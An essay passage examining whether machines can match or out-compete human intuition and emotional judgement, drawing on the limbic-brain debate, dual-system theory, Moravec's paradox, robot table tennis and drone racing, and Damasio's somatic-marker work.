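# Can machines match human intuition and emotional judgement, and how soon?

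## The claim, and what its terms mean

Intuition is quick judgement whose steps the person cannot report. A nurse may glance at a patient whose readings all look normal and sense that he is getting worse. If a colleague asks why, she may only be able to say that he seems different from an hour ago. People use such judgements to read faces, gauge risks, guess at motives and pick moves in games. Feelings often come with them, as when the nurse is uneasy before she can give a reason. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work that people do by slow, explicit thinking, writers disagree about whether and when it will also surpass people at intuitive judgement.

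Those who expect humans to keep their advantage argue that intuition draws on emotional machinery that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers cannot easily copy something that took so long to evolve, the argument goes, and a machine without it will read people and dangers worse than people do. They conclude that machines will not outperform human intuition and emotional judgement soon, however good they become at calculation or code. The opposing view is that fast judgement is what learned systems acquire best. A learned system is a machine whose abilities come mainly from training on data or experience. On this view, scaling the system, which means giving it more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), will close any remaining gap.

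No single text sets out the whole case for human advantage. *The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) supplies much of the biological argument. Stewart locates the advantage in the central nervous system, which gives people pain, fear and love, and which he thinks can only be grown, not manufactured or simulated. He expects AI to become better than people at almost everything relatively soon, but he reserves ethical understanding and fitness to lead for people. A 2015 essay on the website Edge makes a competitive claim that Stewart avoids, that humans will prevail over machines partly through "primal, often disreputable qualities" such as cunning, deception, revenge and unpredictability, which befuddle less flexible opponents.

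In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College reject the idea that humans have a built-in edge over machines. They point out that the American policy of keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions rests on faith in human intuition, and they think the facts do not justify that faith. They do not claim that machines are already better. They allow that expert intuition "may yet prove itself" an inherent human advantage, but say that only hard testing could show it.

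### Five premises

Putting the scattered pieces in order gives an argument with five premises.

1. Faculties that evolved early are harder to copy than faculties that evolved late. The nurse's alarm at a grey face has a much longer ancestry than her arithmetic with drug doses. (Roboticists know a relative of this idea as Moravec's paradox.)
2. Good fast judgement depends on emotion. Her unease helps her to detect the decline; it is more than a side effect of having detected it.
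3. People judge faster than learned systems do, and need less experience to become good at it.
4. To beat people where feelings decide, a machine must have the faculty itself. Software that has never worried about anyone could not outdo her at the bedside.
5. What is hard to copy will not come soon.

Together, premises 1 and 2 imply that intuition is hard to copy. That difficulty matters in a contest only if premise 4 is also true, because a machine that can win by other means doesn't need to copy intuition. The difficulty supports a forecast only if it is combined with premise 5. Premise 3, by contrast, compares people with the machines of a given year, so it can be true of one model and false of its successor.

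Stewart's defence of premise 1 shows why the meaning of "copy" matters. He reckons that duplicating the development that gave people their ethical sense would probably take an analogue computer at least the size of the solar system, running for several hundred million years. That estimate covers rerunning evolution, but not building something that does the same job another way, as aircraft designers did without rerunning the evolution of birds.

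### The limbic brain

Popular writing places the old emotional faculty in the limbic brain, a loose name for deep structures such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus. "Limbic" comes from the Latin for "edge", and the French anatomist Paul Broca applied it to a ring-shaped region of the cortex. The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean introduced the term "limbic system" in 1952 and the theory of the "triune", or three-in-one, brain in 1970, according to McGill University's *History Module*. As summarised in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022), the theory holds that the basal ganglia and brainstem, a legacy of reptiles, handle movement and basic life functions, while the limbic system, which early mammals added, handles emotion. The cortex, most prominent in humans, came last in this account and brought reasoning that can overrule the other two. MacLean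 likened the layers to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

Researchers understand some of what these structures do in detail. Much of their knowledge about the amygdala comes from fear conditioning, which *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) reviews. An experimenter plays a tone to a rat and follows it with an electric shock. After a few pairings, often after just one, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, changes its heart rate and blood pressure, and triggers the release of hormones. The sound signal reaches the amygdala's lateral nucleus from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, either directly or through the auditory cortex. The lateral nucleus passes the signal to the central nucleus, which drives the brainstem regions that produce the reactions. Steffen and colleagues describe the hypothalamus as one of the connections through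 which the brain adjusts the heart, hormones and immune system to needs it predicts. If the nurse's pulse quickens at the bedside, circuits like these are responsible.

When a threat appears too briefly for a person to notice, the amygdala responds and the body reacts, but the person reports no fear. Patients with amygdala damage can still, under some conditions, have emotional experiences. From such findings LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, concludes that the amygdala belongs to a "defensive survival circuit", which detects danger and organises a response without awareness, and that the cortex produces felt fear. On this account, her feeling of unease comes from the part of the brain that MacLean's scheme reserved for reason.

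The layered model has held up less well than the study of its parts. MacLean built on earlier anatomists' belief that only mammals had neocortex, the many-layered outer sheet of the brain. On this view, because mammals also reason best, reasoning must belong to the neocortex and emotion to the older tissue beneath. LeDoux recounts that problems emerged almost at once. In the 1950s researchers found that damage to the hippocampus, the centrepiece of the limbic system, severely impairs long-term memory, a cognitive function. In the late 1960s anatomists found a rudimentary equivalent of neocortex in other vertebrates. The model also misdates the bottom layer. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia. After half a century, researchers still had not agreed on criteria for which areas count as limbic. In *Criticisms of the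 limbic system concept*, Barrett observes that the whole brain could qualify if connections are the test. She also cites a patient, Roger, who lost his limbic circuitry to encephalitis and still experiences pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

Psychologists held on to the picture longer than neurobiologists did. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) reviewed the literature and introductory textbooks and found it widespread. The blog post *Psychologists don't really believe that, do they?* (2020) reproduces a passage from the most widely used textbook, whose account starts with "primitive animals, such as sharks", whose brains mainly regulate survival. Steffen and colleagues offer a better comparison, between the human brain and an elephant's trunk. The trunk is a snout in different proportions, with no new organ laid on top, and the human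 brain likewise consists mostly of parts that other vertebrates have.

Some of the old division survives. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, call the lizard-brain story "utterly false", but they also found a pattern in brain volumes across 182 mammal species. After they allowed for the size of a common core of brain parts, species with an unusually large olfactory system tended to have an unusually small neocortex (a correlation of −0.63), while the sizes of the limbic structures rose and fell together. In the nine-banded armadillo, the hippocampus is twice its expected size and the neocortex is smaller than expected by a factor of 2.8. The researchers looked for an explanation in artificial neural networks. Networks for sight, touch and hearing developed orderly maps, in which neighbouring units handle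 neighbouring parts of the input, while networks for smell and for remembering relations developed scattered ones. The division they found is therefore between ways of laying out information, not between feeling and reason.

LeDoux still accepts one of MacLean's ideas, that emotions involve relatively primitive circuits conserved across mammals. This supports premise 1's claim that part of the equipment is old, but not the popular story that engineers have already copied the rational top layer and have yet to reach the emotional one underneath. The nurse's hunch depends on her eyesight, attention and memory of earlier patients as much as on her amygdala, and a machine with good perception and memory already has some of these abilities.

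### Intuition, System 1 and System 2

Herbert Simon, a decision theorist and one of the founders of AI, used "intuition" to mean fast problem-solving whose reasoning the expert cannot describe in detail. On his account in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), a cue in the situation calls up earlier cases that the expert has stored, and those cases supply the answer. Lecture slides from UC Irvine quote him as saying that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In this view, the nurse has watched many patients decline, and a certain mix of colour, posture and breathing calls to mind the pattern and the verdict, but not the list of features behind them.

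The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar in the field. Expert firefighters, as Hill and Gerras describe his work, match a fire to one they remember, check whether the remembered solution fits, and turn to another only if it doesn't. Recognition can also be wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's chance to learn its regularities. Hill and Gerras add prompt, clear feedback as a condition. A hospital ward meets these conditions fairly well, because the nurse often learns within a shift whether she was right. Hill and Gerras distrust commanders' instincts partly because war meets the conditions badly.

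Simon's formula has no place for emotion, and whether a definition of intuition includes emotion can decide the dispute in advance. If intuition is only recognition, premise 2 is false by definition, and any system that recognises patterns already has intuition. If intuition must include a gut feeling, machines that lack such feelings are ruled out without a test. To address problems in Simon's theory, *Expertise and Intuition* proposes one that allows for emotion. Its examples are a radiologist's near-instant diagnosis and a chess grandmaster's instant sight of a good move. The definition at the start of this section, quick judgement whose steps the person cannot report, leaves open whether intuition must involve emotion.

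Many writers describe the same contrast as one between two systems. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made them famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 thinking, such as recognising a face, is fast, effortless, automatic and closed to introspection. System 2 thinking, such as doing long division, is slow, effortful and sequential. The nurse's first glance belongs to System 1. When she takes the patient's temperature, lists what might be wrong and looks for signs that would rule out each possibility, she is using what the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, writing about diagnosis, classes as System 2.

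The labels involve more theory than they appear to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, by the AI researcher Roitman (2026), includes a comparison adapted from Kahneman and from Stanovich and West that also describes System 1 as "old, shared with animals" and System 2 as recent and uniquely human. Accepting all of these descriptions means accepting a good part of premise 1. Roitman also reports the objections. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul pointed out that the properties do not always occur together in experiments, since a process can be fast and deliberate, or slow and automatic. Magda Osman argued that a single system whose representations vary by degrees would fit the evidence equally well. It is therefore safer to treat speed, effort, awareness and evolutionary age as separate questions about any judgement, whether a person or a machine makes it.

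### Are language models intuitive?

Language models are a useful test of these terms because two recent works classify them in opposite ways. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines". *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats them as large-scale analogues of System 1 and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who described such models in his Nobel lecture as better at "modelling human intuition rather than human reasoning".

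The disagreement has a mechanical source. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the layers of the network, and the model then adds the new token to its input and runs again. An answer of *T* tokens therefore takes *T* forward passes, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

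$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \cdot P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \cdots P(w_T \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

Here *q* is the prompt, and the *w*s are the tokens of the answer in order. Roitman focuses on the product, which is computed one token at a time. This is slow, and a model can use the sequence to work through a problem in writing before committing to an answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on what determines each factor, namely associations that come from a vast body of text and that nobody can easily inspect. Both are accurate descriptions of a model, which deliberates by Roitman's standard and has hunches by the other. Roitman himself reports AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's view that deep learning mainly implements System 1. Both works explicitly use the two-system language as a metaphor and make no claim about minds.

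A more useful distinction is between two ways the same model can answer. If it is given the patient's chart and must reply with one word, "stable" or "worse", it produces the answer in one forward pass or a very few, with no written steps. This is the closest a language model comes to intuition. If it first writes out what the pulse and the breathing rate suggest, it is deliberating. Rosenbacke and colleagues list a lack of self-correction and failure when faced with true novelty among the marks of an intuitive system. As a description of language models, this fits the one-word answer much better than the reasoning models that developers have since trained to think at length before answering.

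Written reasoning still may not be a true report of how a choice was made, and the same is true of people's explanations. In the early experiments that Roitman recounts, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that subjects often chose based on superficial features of the problem, then made up logical justifications. The nurse who says afterwards that the patient's breathing was the reason may be guessing too.

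### Three meanings of "quickly"

The claim that machines will not quickly match human intuition is easy to misread, because "quickly" can refer to three different things.

Response speed is how long one judgement takes. Roitman says a typical language model takes between half a second and five seconds to make a simple decision, while a specialised model, which decides in one or a few passes, takes 10 to 70 milliseconds. He cautions that these figures vary considerably with hardware and input length. According to his table, human System 1 also works in milliseconds. On response speed alone, premise 3 looks weak.

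Learning speed is how much experience a person, animal or machine needs to make good judgements in a new domain. Humans and animals can learn from impressively little, and one shock can be enough for the rat. Rosenbacke and colleagues list learning "from massive data" as a characteristic of language models. Hill and Gerras reply that this is an outdated view of how AI learns, since newer systems can pick up a task from a few examples or none. Both can be right, because the amount of experience depends on when we start counting. A trained model that learns a task from three examples has already read more than any person could, and the rat was born with a circuit that evolved to respond to danger. The nurse needed years on the ward, as well as a childhood of looking at faces.

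Arrival time is the date by which machines reach a given ability, and it is the only one of the three speeds that "soon" refers to. The Edge essay makes a claim about arrival time when it describes engineers as "far from" building teams of Machiavellian robots. The other two speeds tell us very little about arrival time. A system that answers in 20 milliseconds could still be decades away, and one that needs a million times the nurse's experience could be on sale next year if someone could gather that experience. An argument that moves from "human intuition is fast" to "machines will not match it soon" therefore confuses response speed with arrival time.

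### Matching a faculty and out-competing its owner

A machine matches a human faculty if it has the same faculty or one that works the same way. To out-compete a person, it only has to get better results at the tasks the person uses that faculty for. A hospital could test whether a monitoring program out-competes a nurse without any theory of emotion. It would let each raise the same number of alarms, record which patients deteriorated over the following day, and count how many of those declines each had caught. If the program caught more, it has out-competed the nurse at detecting decline, whether or not anything in it resembles worry.

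Premise 4 denies that this can happen where feelings decide, but the psychologist Paul Meehl produced early evidence against it by comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Formulas have no gut feelings, yet Hill and Gerras report that these, often very crude, consistently did as well or better. They conclude that to demand human-like processes of a machine "confuses ways for ends". Meehl's result is limited, though, because a formula works on inputs that someone supplies, and a large part of the nurse's skill is noticing that the patient's face has changed since the last round.

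Stewart believes more firmly than anyone here that machines cannot have the faculty, but he concedes most of the contest. He writes that AI systems will probably one day read the small signs of hidden distress in a friend's eyes and voice, and will still feel nothing. He compares them to psychopaths, who simulate empathy and are sometimes much better than other people at winning trust. He intends this as a warning about machines that might turn on the people who trust them, but the example is also awkward for premise 4, because psychopaths lack the feeling and for that very reason do better in a contest over feelings. The Edge essay depends on the premise more than Stewart does, because its whole case is that primal qualities win contests. It asks whether engineers could program deception, rage or revenge into a machine, and adds that this would take more than a superficial imitation of human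 emotion. But a bluff at cards works if the opponent folds, whatever the bluffer feels.

Premise 4 is strongest where people want the feeling itself. A frightened patient may want someone to worry about him, and a program that only predicts his decline does not give him that, however early it raises the alarm. The program's accuracy is irrelevant here, as are forecasts of when machines will become more accurate.

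## Whether faculties that evolved early are harder to copy

Premise 1 comes from robotics. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers came to call this Moravec's paradox. For example, it is now easier to build a robot that can choose moves that beat a grandmaster than one that can move the chess pieces.

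Moravec explained the pattern by how long ago each faculty evolved. He thought that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of surviving, whereas abstract thought is a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they take both for granted. In his view, reasoning is not especially difficult in itself, but feels difficult because people have not yet mastered it.

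Faculties that evolved early may be harder to copy because natural selection has had longer to improve them. An old faculty should therefore be closer to the best available design than a recent one, and harder for an engineer starting from scratch to match. This reasoning fails if the faculty was under little selection pressure, if selection produced a good design early and left nothing to improve, or if engineers have an easier way to reach the same performance.

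### A genome too small for the brain

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that Moravec was partly right, but that a faculty's age alone can't explain how hard it is to copy. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore asks what evolution could have been optimising, and begins by counting information.

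The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one stores a single byte, the brain holds

$$10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 100 \text{ terabytes}.$$

The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Erdil estimates that it contains about 400 megabytes of information, while counting two bits per base pair would give 750. Either amount is more than 100,000 times too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections. The genome can therefore specify at most the brain's general architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts. Everything else has to come from experience within one lifetime.

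Training adjusts every parameter of an artificial network directly, whereas natural selection has to work through a small, compressed genome, as *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Erdil compares natural selection to a search for good ways to design and train a network. The training itself, which is a person's own learning, takes little computation by modern standards. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds it takes a person to reach 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation and far more data. Erdil infers that where people still did better, they must have had better learning algorithms.

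Erdil expects to find those algorithms in skills that are old, because selection is slow, and where doing better greatly improved survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but a gifted communicator gains little among animals that cannot understand it. General reasoning is valuable but too recent. He adds that a machine can make up for worse algorithms if it can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. This narrows the premise to the claim that old, heavily selected faculties are harder to copy *when data are scarce*.

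Erdil also offers a way to recognise a skill that evolution has heavily tuned. Long selection on a trait leaves little variation in it, so the best person should be only slightly better than the median. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as the average, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. We tend to call a skill easy when nearly everyone has it, so we misjudge which skills are simple. A reader of the essay objected that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast however long they trained. Another replied that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics is not. The fastest marathon takes about two hours and a walker needs about nine, or 4.5 times as long, whereas a random person given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players.

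Erdil's argument is circular, as he partly admits. Long selection only matters if better designs were still available, and his main reason for believing they were is that AI systems did poorly at some of these tasks, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. He in effect concedes that this evidence is not decisive, and he presents the whole picture as speculative.

The genome argument also reduces how much engineers would have to copy. Stewart's estimate was for rerunning hundreds of millions of years of development. If Erdil is right, the part of the result that genes carry fits on a memory stick. Short instructions can still be very hard to find, but their length gives no reason to think that engineers would have to repeat the search that found them.

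### An untested rule

In a 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. Choosing the sample is the difficult part. Researchers who say that the paradox fits their experience are thinking of tasks that AI researchers find interesting, which come from two corners of the plot. Tasks that people do easily and machines can't yet do, such as playing football, make good research problems because people show that they are possible. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, make money. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both and do little serious work on those that are hard for both. He puts in this last group the thousands of problems that computer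 scientists have proved "NP-complete", a result that gives strong mathematical grounds for expecting them to stay hard.

Invented scores show how much this selection can do. In the table, 1 means trivial and 10 means out of reach.

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines | Do researchers discuss it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Say which of two pictures is brighter | 1 | 1 | No |
| Play noughts and crosses | 2 | 1 | No |
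| Fold a shirt | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Play football | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Find one sentence among a million web pages | 9 | 2 | Yes |
| Pick next year's hit song | 9 | 9 | Rarely |
| Read an undeciphered script | 10 | 10 | Rarely |

Across the four tasks that researchers discuss, the correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines is −0.95, almost exactly the inverse relationship that Moravec's paradox describes. Across all eight tasks, it is +0.25. Nobody knows what the correlation would be in a fair sample of real tasks, so Narayanan concludes that the paradox reflects which problems the AI community finds worth working on and doesn't predict which one AI will solve next.

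This weakens the paradox more than it weakens premise 1. The paradox compares difficulty for people with difficulty for machines, while the premise compares evolutionary age with difficulty for machines, so someone could accept the premise without accepting the paradox. But the premise is no better tested. Testing it would also require rating tasks by age and by past selection, and would raise the same question of which tasks to include.

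Computer vision is Narayanan's counterexample. Researchers used to cite it as a standard case of the paradox, but they stopped after deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, sharply improved machines' recognition of objects around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. According to Narayanan, progress came only once researchers started using graphics processors, the chips that make such training practical. If he is right, a lack of computing power held vision back, and the billion years of evolutionary tuning was no great obstacle. The order of events also fits poorly with Moravec's argument, because machines improved sharply at recognising objects several years before AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go, a game far younger than eyesight.

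Erdil can explain why machines do well at vision, because photographs are plentiful and his version of the argument lets data make up for weaker algorithms. Recognising the objects in a photograph is also only part of seeing. But anyone who defends premise 1 this way gives up its simple version, in which a faculty's age is enough to make it hard to copy.

### Is reasoning really the easy part?

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. The reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as the block-stacking planner STRIPS, worked only in closed worlds with fully specified rules and quickly went wrong in the real world. Open-ended reasoning takes common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for machines. Narayanan suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities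 underneath. He wrote that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved".

By the autumn of 2026 that claim was too strong. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Narayanan had guessed that AI reasoning is limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and reliable ways to check an answer. That partly answers the objection, because mathematics has better verifiers than any other field.

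His view is harder to defend in medicine, where he had suggested that machines could not quickly become superhuman at reasoning because the world's medical knowledge limits them as it limits doctors. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reports that its system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. A limit on medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the physicians' lower score, since the same knowledge was available to both sides, although simulated cases with known answers are tidier than real patients.

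His claim has held up better in research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Machines have thus been quick to learn reasoning, which evolved recently, where someone can check the answers, and slower elsewhere. This fits Moravec's view of how soon machines would master reasoning, but it suggests that ease of checking matters at least as much as how long ago a faculty evolved.

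### Table tennis

If old faculties are hard to copy, fast bodily skill should be the clearest example. Roboticists have been building table-tennis machines since 1983, but for four decades none rose above amateur level in competition. In April 2026 *Nature* published a study of Ace, a robot that Sony's research arm had tested a year earlier under official rules (Sony AI, 2026). Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, defined as athletes with more than ten years' experience who train about 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026). It lost both matches against professionals, though it took one game from one of them.

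Ace reacts much faster than any person. It takes 20.2 milliseconds to go from seeing to acting, against roughly 230 for elite players, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). Nine ordinary cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second. Three other camera systems, which register only changes in the image, measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second. They do this by tracking the logo printed on the ball, according to Fortune (2026). A custom arm with eight joints makes the stroke.

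Ace learned its strokes in a simulator instead of having engineers write them by hand. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. A second network, the critic, scored Ace's choices. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the network that controlled the arm got only the noisy readings it would have in a real match. Scores based on this exact information helped the controlling network learn to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's flight. Peter Dürr, who led the project, had not expected this to work.

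The robot could also deal with surprises, returning balls that had clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. It scored 16 points directly from its serve, while the elite players scored eight from theirs. Nature Asia reported that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura, after watching one of the robot's shots, said he had never thought it possible and now believed that humans could play it too.

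Ace then improved quickly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace played eight current or former ranked professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, once ranked fifth. It did less well against the men, winning one in three matches against one of them, half against another and none against a third. These results deserve somewhat less weight than the *Nature* study, because Sony AI published them itself and five of the nine sessions had no external umpire. Ace may also have benefited from being unfamiliar to the players at first, although one who came back three weeks later did worse.

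Most of the improvement came from retraining. The engineers roughly doubled the size of the network that controls rallies, made the critic about eight times larger, and added shots from real matches to the training. They also fitted stronger motors and took more than four kilograms off the robot's base. Ace now hits about as hard as the professionals but can't match their heaviest spin. Hirano guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women and around fiftieth among men.

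### Drone racing

Ace had a dozen camera systems on a court that its makers had built, but a racing drone has beaten humans with much less equipment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), a Delft University of Technology study published in *Science Robotics* in October, describes a drone that carried one camera and a motion sensor and did all its computing on board. In April 2025 it entered a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, on a course of 11 square gates in a hall that the organisers had chosen, and beat three human world champions in a row. An earlier drone had beaten champions in 2022, but in a controlled laboratory setting (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

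The network that flies the drone is tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It learned in a simulator whose physics the researchers varied at random, often by 40 or 50% in each parameter, so that the real drone would be just one more variation. The drone flew two laps in 17.18 seconds in its quarter-final and 16.59 in its semi-final. The published results list no finishing times for its human opponents in those races, or for either side in the final, so they don't show how close the races were. The fastest human time they list for the tournament is 19.14 seconds.

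The drone was less reliable at higher speeds. The version that won the time trial for autonomous drones completed five of its seven flights (71%), while a much slower version completed 88% of its 43. The drone also needed rectangular gates of a known shape and a map of their positions. Bahnam and colleagues point out that human pilots adapt to other gate shapes with no training. The drone also couldn't detect other drones, and it flew into a competitor in a four-drone race.

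Some of these weaknesses did not last. At the next championship, in January 2026, the Delft laboratory won the main race among several autonomous drones, which had to avoid each other. But a human could still beat the fastest autonomous drone at the event, built by the Technology Innovation Institute. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) reports that it was tied at four wins each with the human champion, Minchan Kim, in a best-of-nine match when it clipped a gate in the last race. DroneLife (2026) adds that it could not recover. *On Your Own* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper on an autonomous racing drone, likewise found that its system matched professional pilots, with or without tracking equipment in the arena.

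Drone racing is a less pure test of premise 1 than table tennis, because pilots apply old eyesight to a very new task, steering a quadcopter through goggles. But the sport's history shows that a slow start can be a poor guide to later progress. Autonomous drones reached 0.6 metres per second at the first of these competitions in 2016, 22 in the laboratory win of 2022 and 28 in Abu Dhabi in 2025. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) describes similar progress in autonomous racing cars, which could once barely get round the track but had come within a few seconds of human pace.

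### From the arena to the household

These machines succeeded at tasks that their makers could simulate well. A table-tennis ball has a standard size and weight, and physicists know how it flies and bounces. Even so, the Sony team's simulator overestimated the drag on very fast shots, an error the team discovered only when stronger opponents hit harder. A racing drone needs a good model of one aircraft and one kind of gate. Some experiments also simplify perception. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones raced a human pilot in an arena where 42 motion-capture cameras supplied positions up to 400 times a second. The Delft drone flew without outside cameras but still needed a predictable course.

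Housework is much less regular. A robot that clears a kitchen has to handle objects that vary in shape and weight, many of them soft, slippery or half hidden, and no two kitchens are alike. The nurse faces similar difficulties when she turns a heavy patient in bed without pulling out his drip. Erdil expected plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to keep their work longer than mathematicians for similar reasons, and the part of his forecast about mathematicians has held up well. Narayanan warns against taking comfort from it. He points out that people once thought of vision as the hard problem, and that a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision did.

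For movement, then, a modest form of premise 1 is defensible. Machines mastered chess decades before table tennis, and they still do best where people have made the physical world predictable. But evolutionary age is only one possible reason. Robot bodies are expensive, slow to practise with and easy to break, and there is far less recorded movement than text on the internet. These obstacles would exist even if walking had evolved recently.

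### Does the premise carry over to feelings?

Fear meets both of Erdil's conditions, since the ability to detect danger is ancient and failing to detect it can be fatal. Yet the part of fear that neuroscientists understand best is fairly simple. A rat that learns to freeze at a tone has formed an association that a short program can also learn. A faculty that evolved early can therefore be simple, especially if it is an instinct that has to be encoded in a small genome.

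It is harder to say how difficult judging other people is to copy. Erdil thinks that selection did little for communication because a good communicator needs good listeners. But reading a rival's mood is useful even if the rival can read nobody, so social judgement may be more finely tuned than language and, on his theory, harder to copy. His point about data suggests that it is easier. People have filled books, films and message boards with accounts of what they felt and why, and a machine can study these without physical equipment. But it has no simulator, because nobody can model a grieving man as exactly as a spinning ball, and often nobody can check whether a guess about his feelings was right.

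The robot contests cannot settle this, because they removed emotional judgement from the game. Hirano said that against a person she notices when an opponent is discouraged and attacks harder to break their spirit. Ace showed no discouragement and started again after each mistake, which she found "incredibly difficult". It beat her by tracking the ball and didn't need to judge her mood.

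## Whether good decisions depend on emotion

A table-tennis rally is a narrower problem than choosing a business partner or deciding which patient to see first. Premise 2 is that good fast judgement depends on emotion. The best-known evidence for it is the case of a man who lost much of his emotion and, apparently as a result, could no longer manage his life.

### Elliot

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot. Elliot was in his thirties, with a family and a good job at a business firm, when he developed a brain tumour. It grew to the size of a small orange and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had destroyed. The worst damage was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

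Elliot could still talk intelligently about politics and business. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance, or he might stop sorting and read one of them all day. He lost that job and then others. He put all his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a brief second one that his family and friends had opposed.

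Damasio tested Elliot and found no intellectual defect. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. Most patients with frontal damage fail a card-sorting test in which the player has to notice that the sorting rule has changed, but Elliot passed it easily. He could suggest ways to placate a spouse after breaking a flower pot, predict how a social scene would end and reason well about moral dilemmas. After listing many workable options in one session, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

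But his feelings had changed a great deal. He described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio, listening, thought he was suffering more than Elliot was. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. By then Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with this kind of damage, and all of them made poor decisions and had flat emotions.

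That striking pattern doesn't show that the flat emotion caused the poor decisions, because the same piece of cortex could contribute separately to emotion and decision-making.

### Somatic markers

In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996), Damasio argues that the emotion does matter. He proposes that when a situation turns out badly for someone, the ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that came with it. When a similar situation arises, the link brings back the bodily state, partly through the amygdala, and this "somatic marker" tags an option as bad before the person has reasoned about it. Other markers tag options as good. The person can then reject most options at once and reason carefully about the few that remain. On this account, the nurse's unease is a marker left by earlier patients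 who had the same look and then collapsed.

Without markers, all options look about equally good, and the person has to work through them one by one. Damasio asked another patient with ventromedial damage to choose between two dates for his next visit. For most of half an hour, the man listed reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the possible weather. When the researchers told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left.

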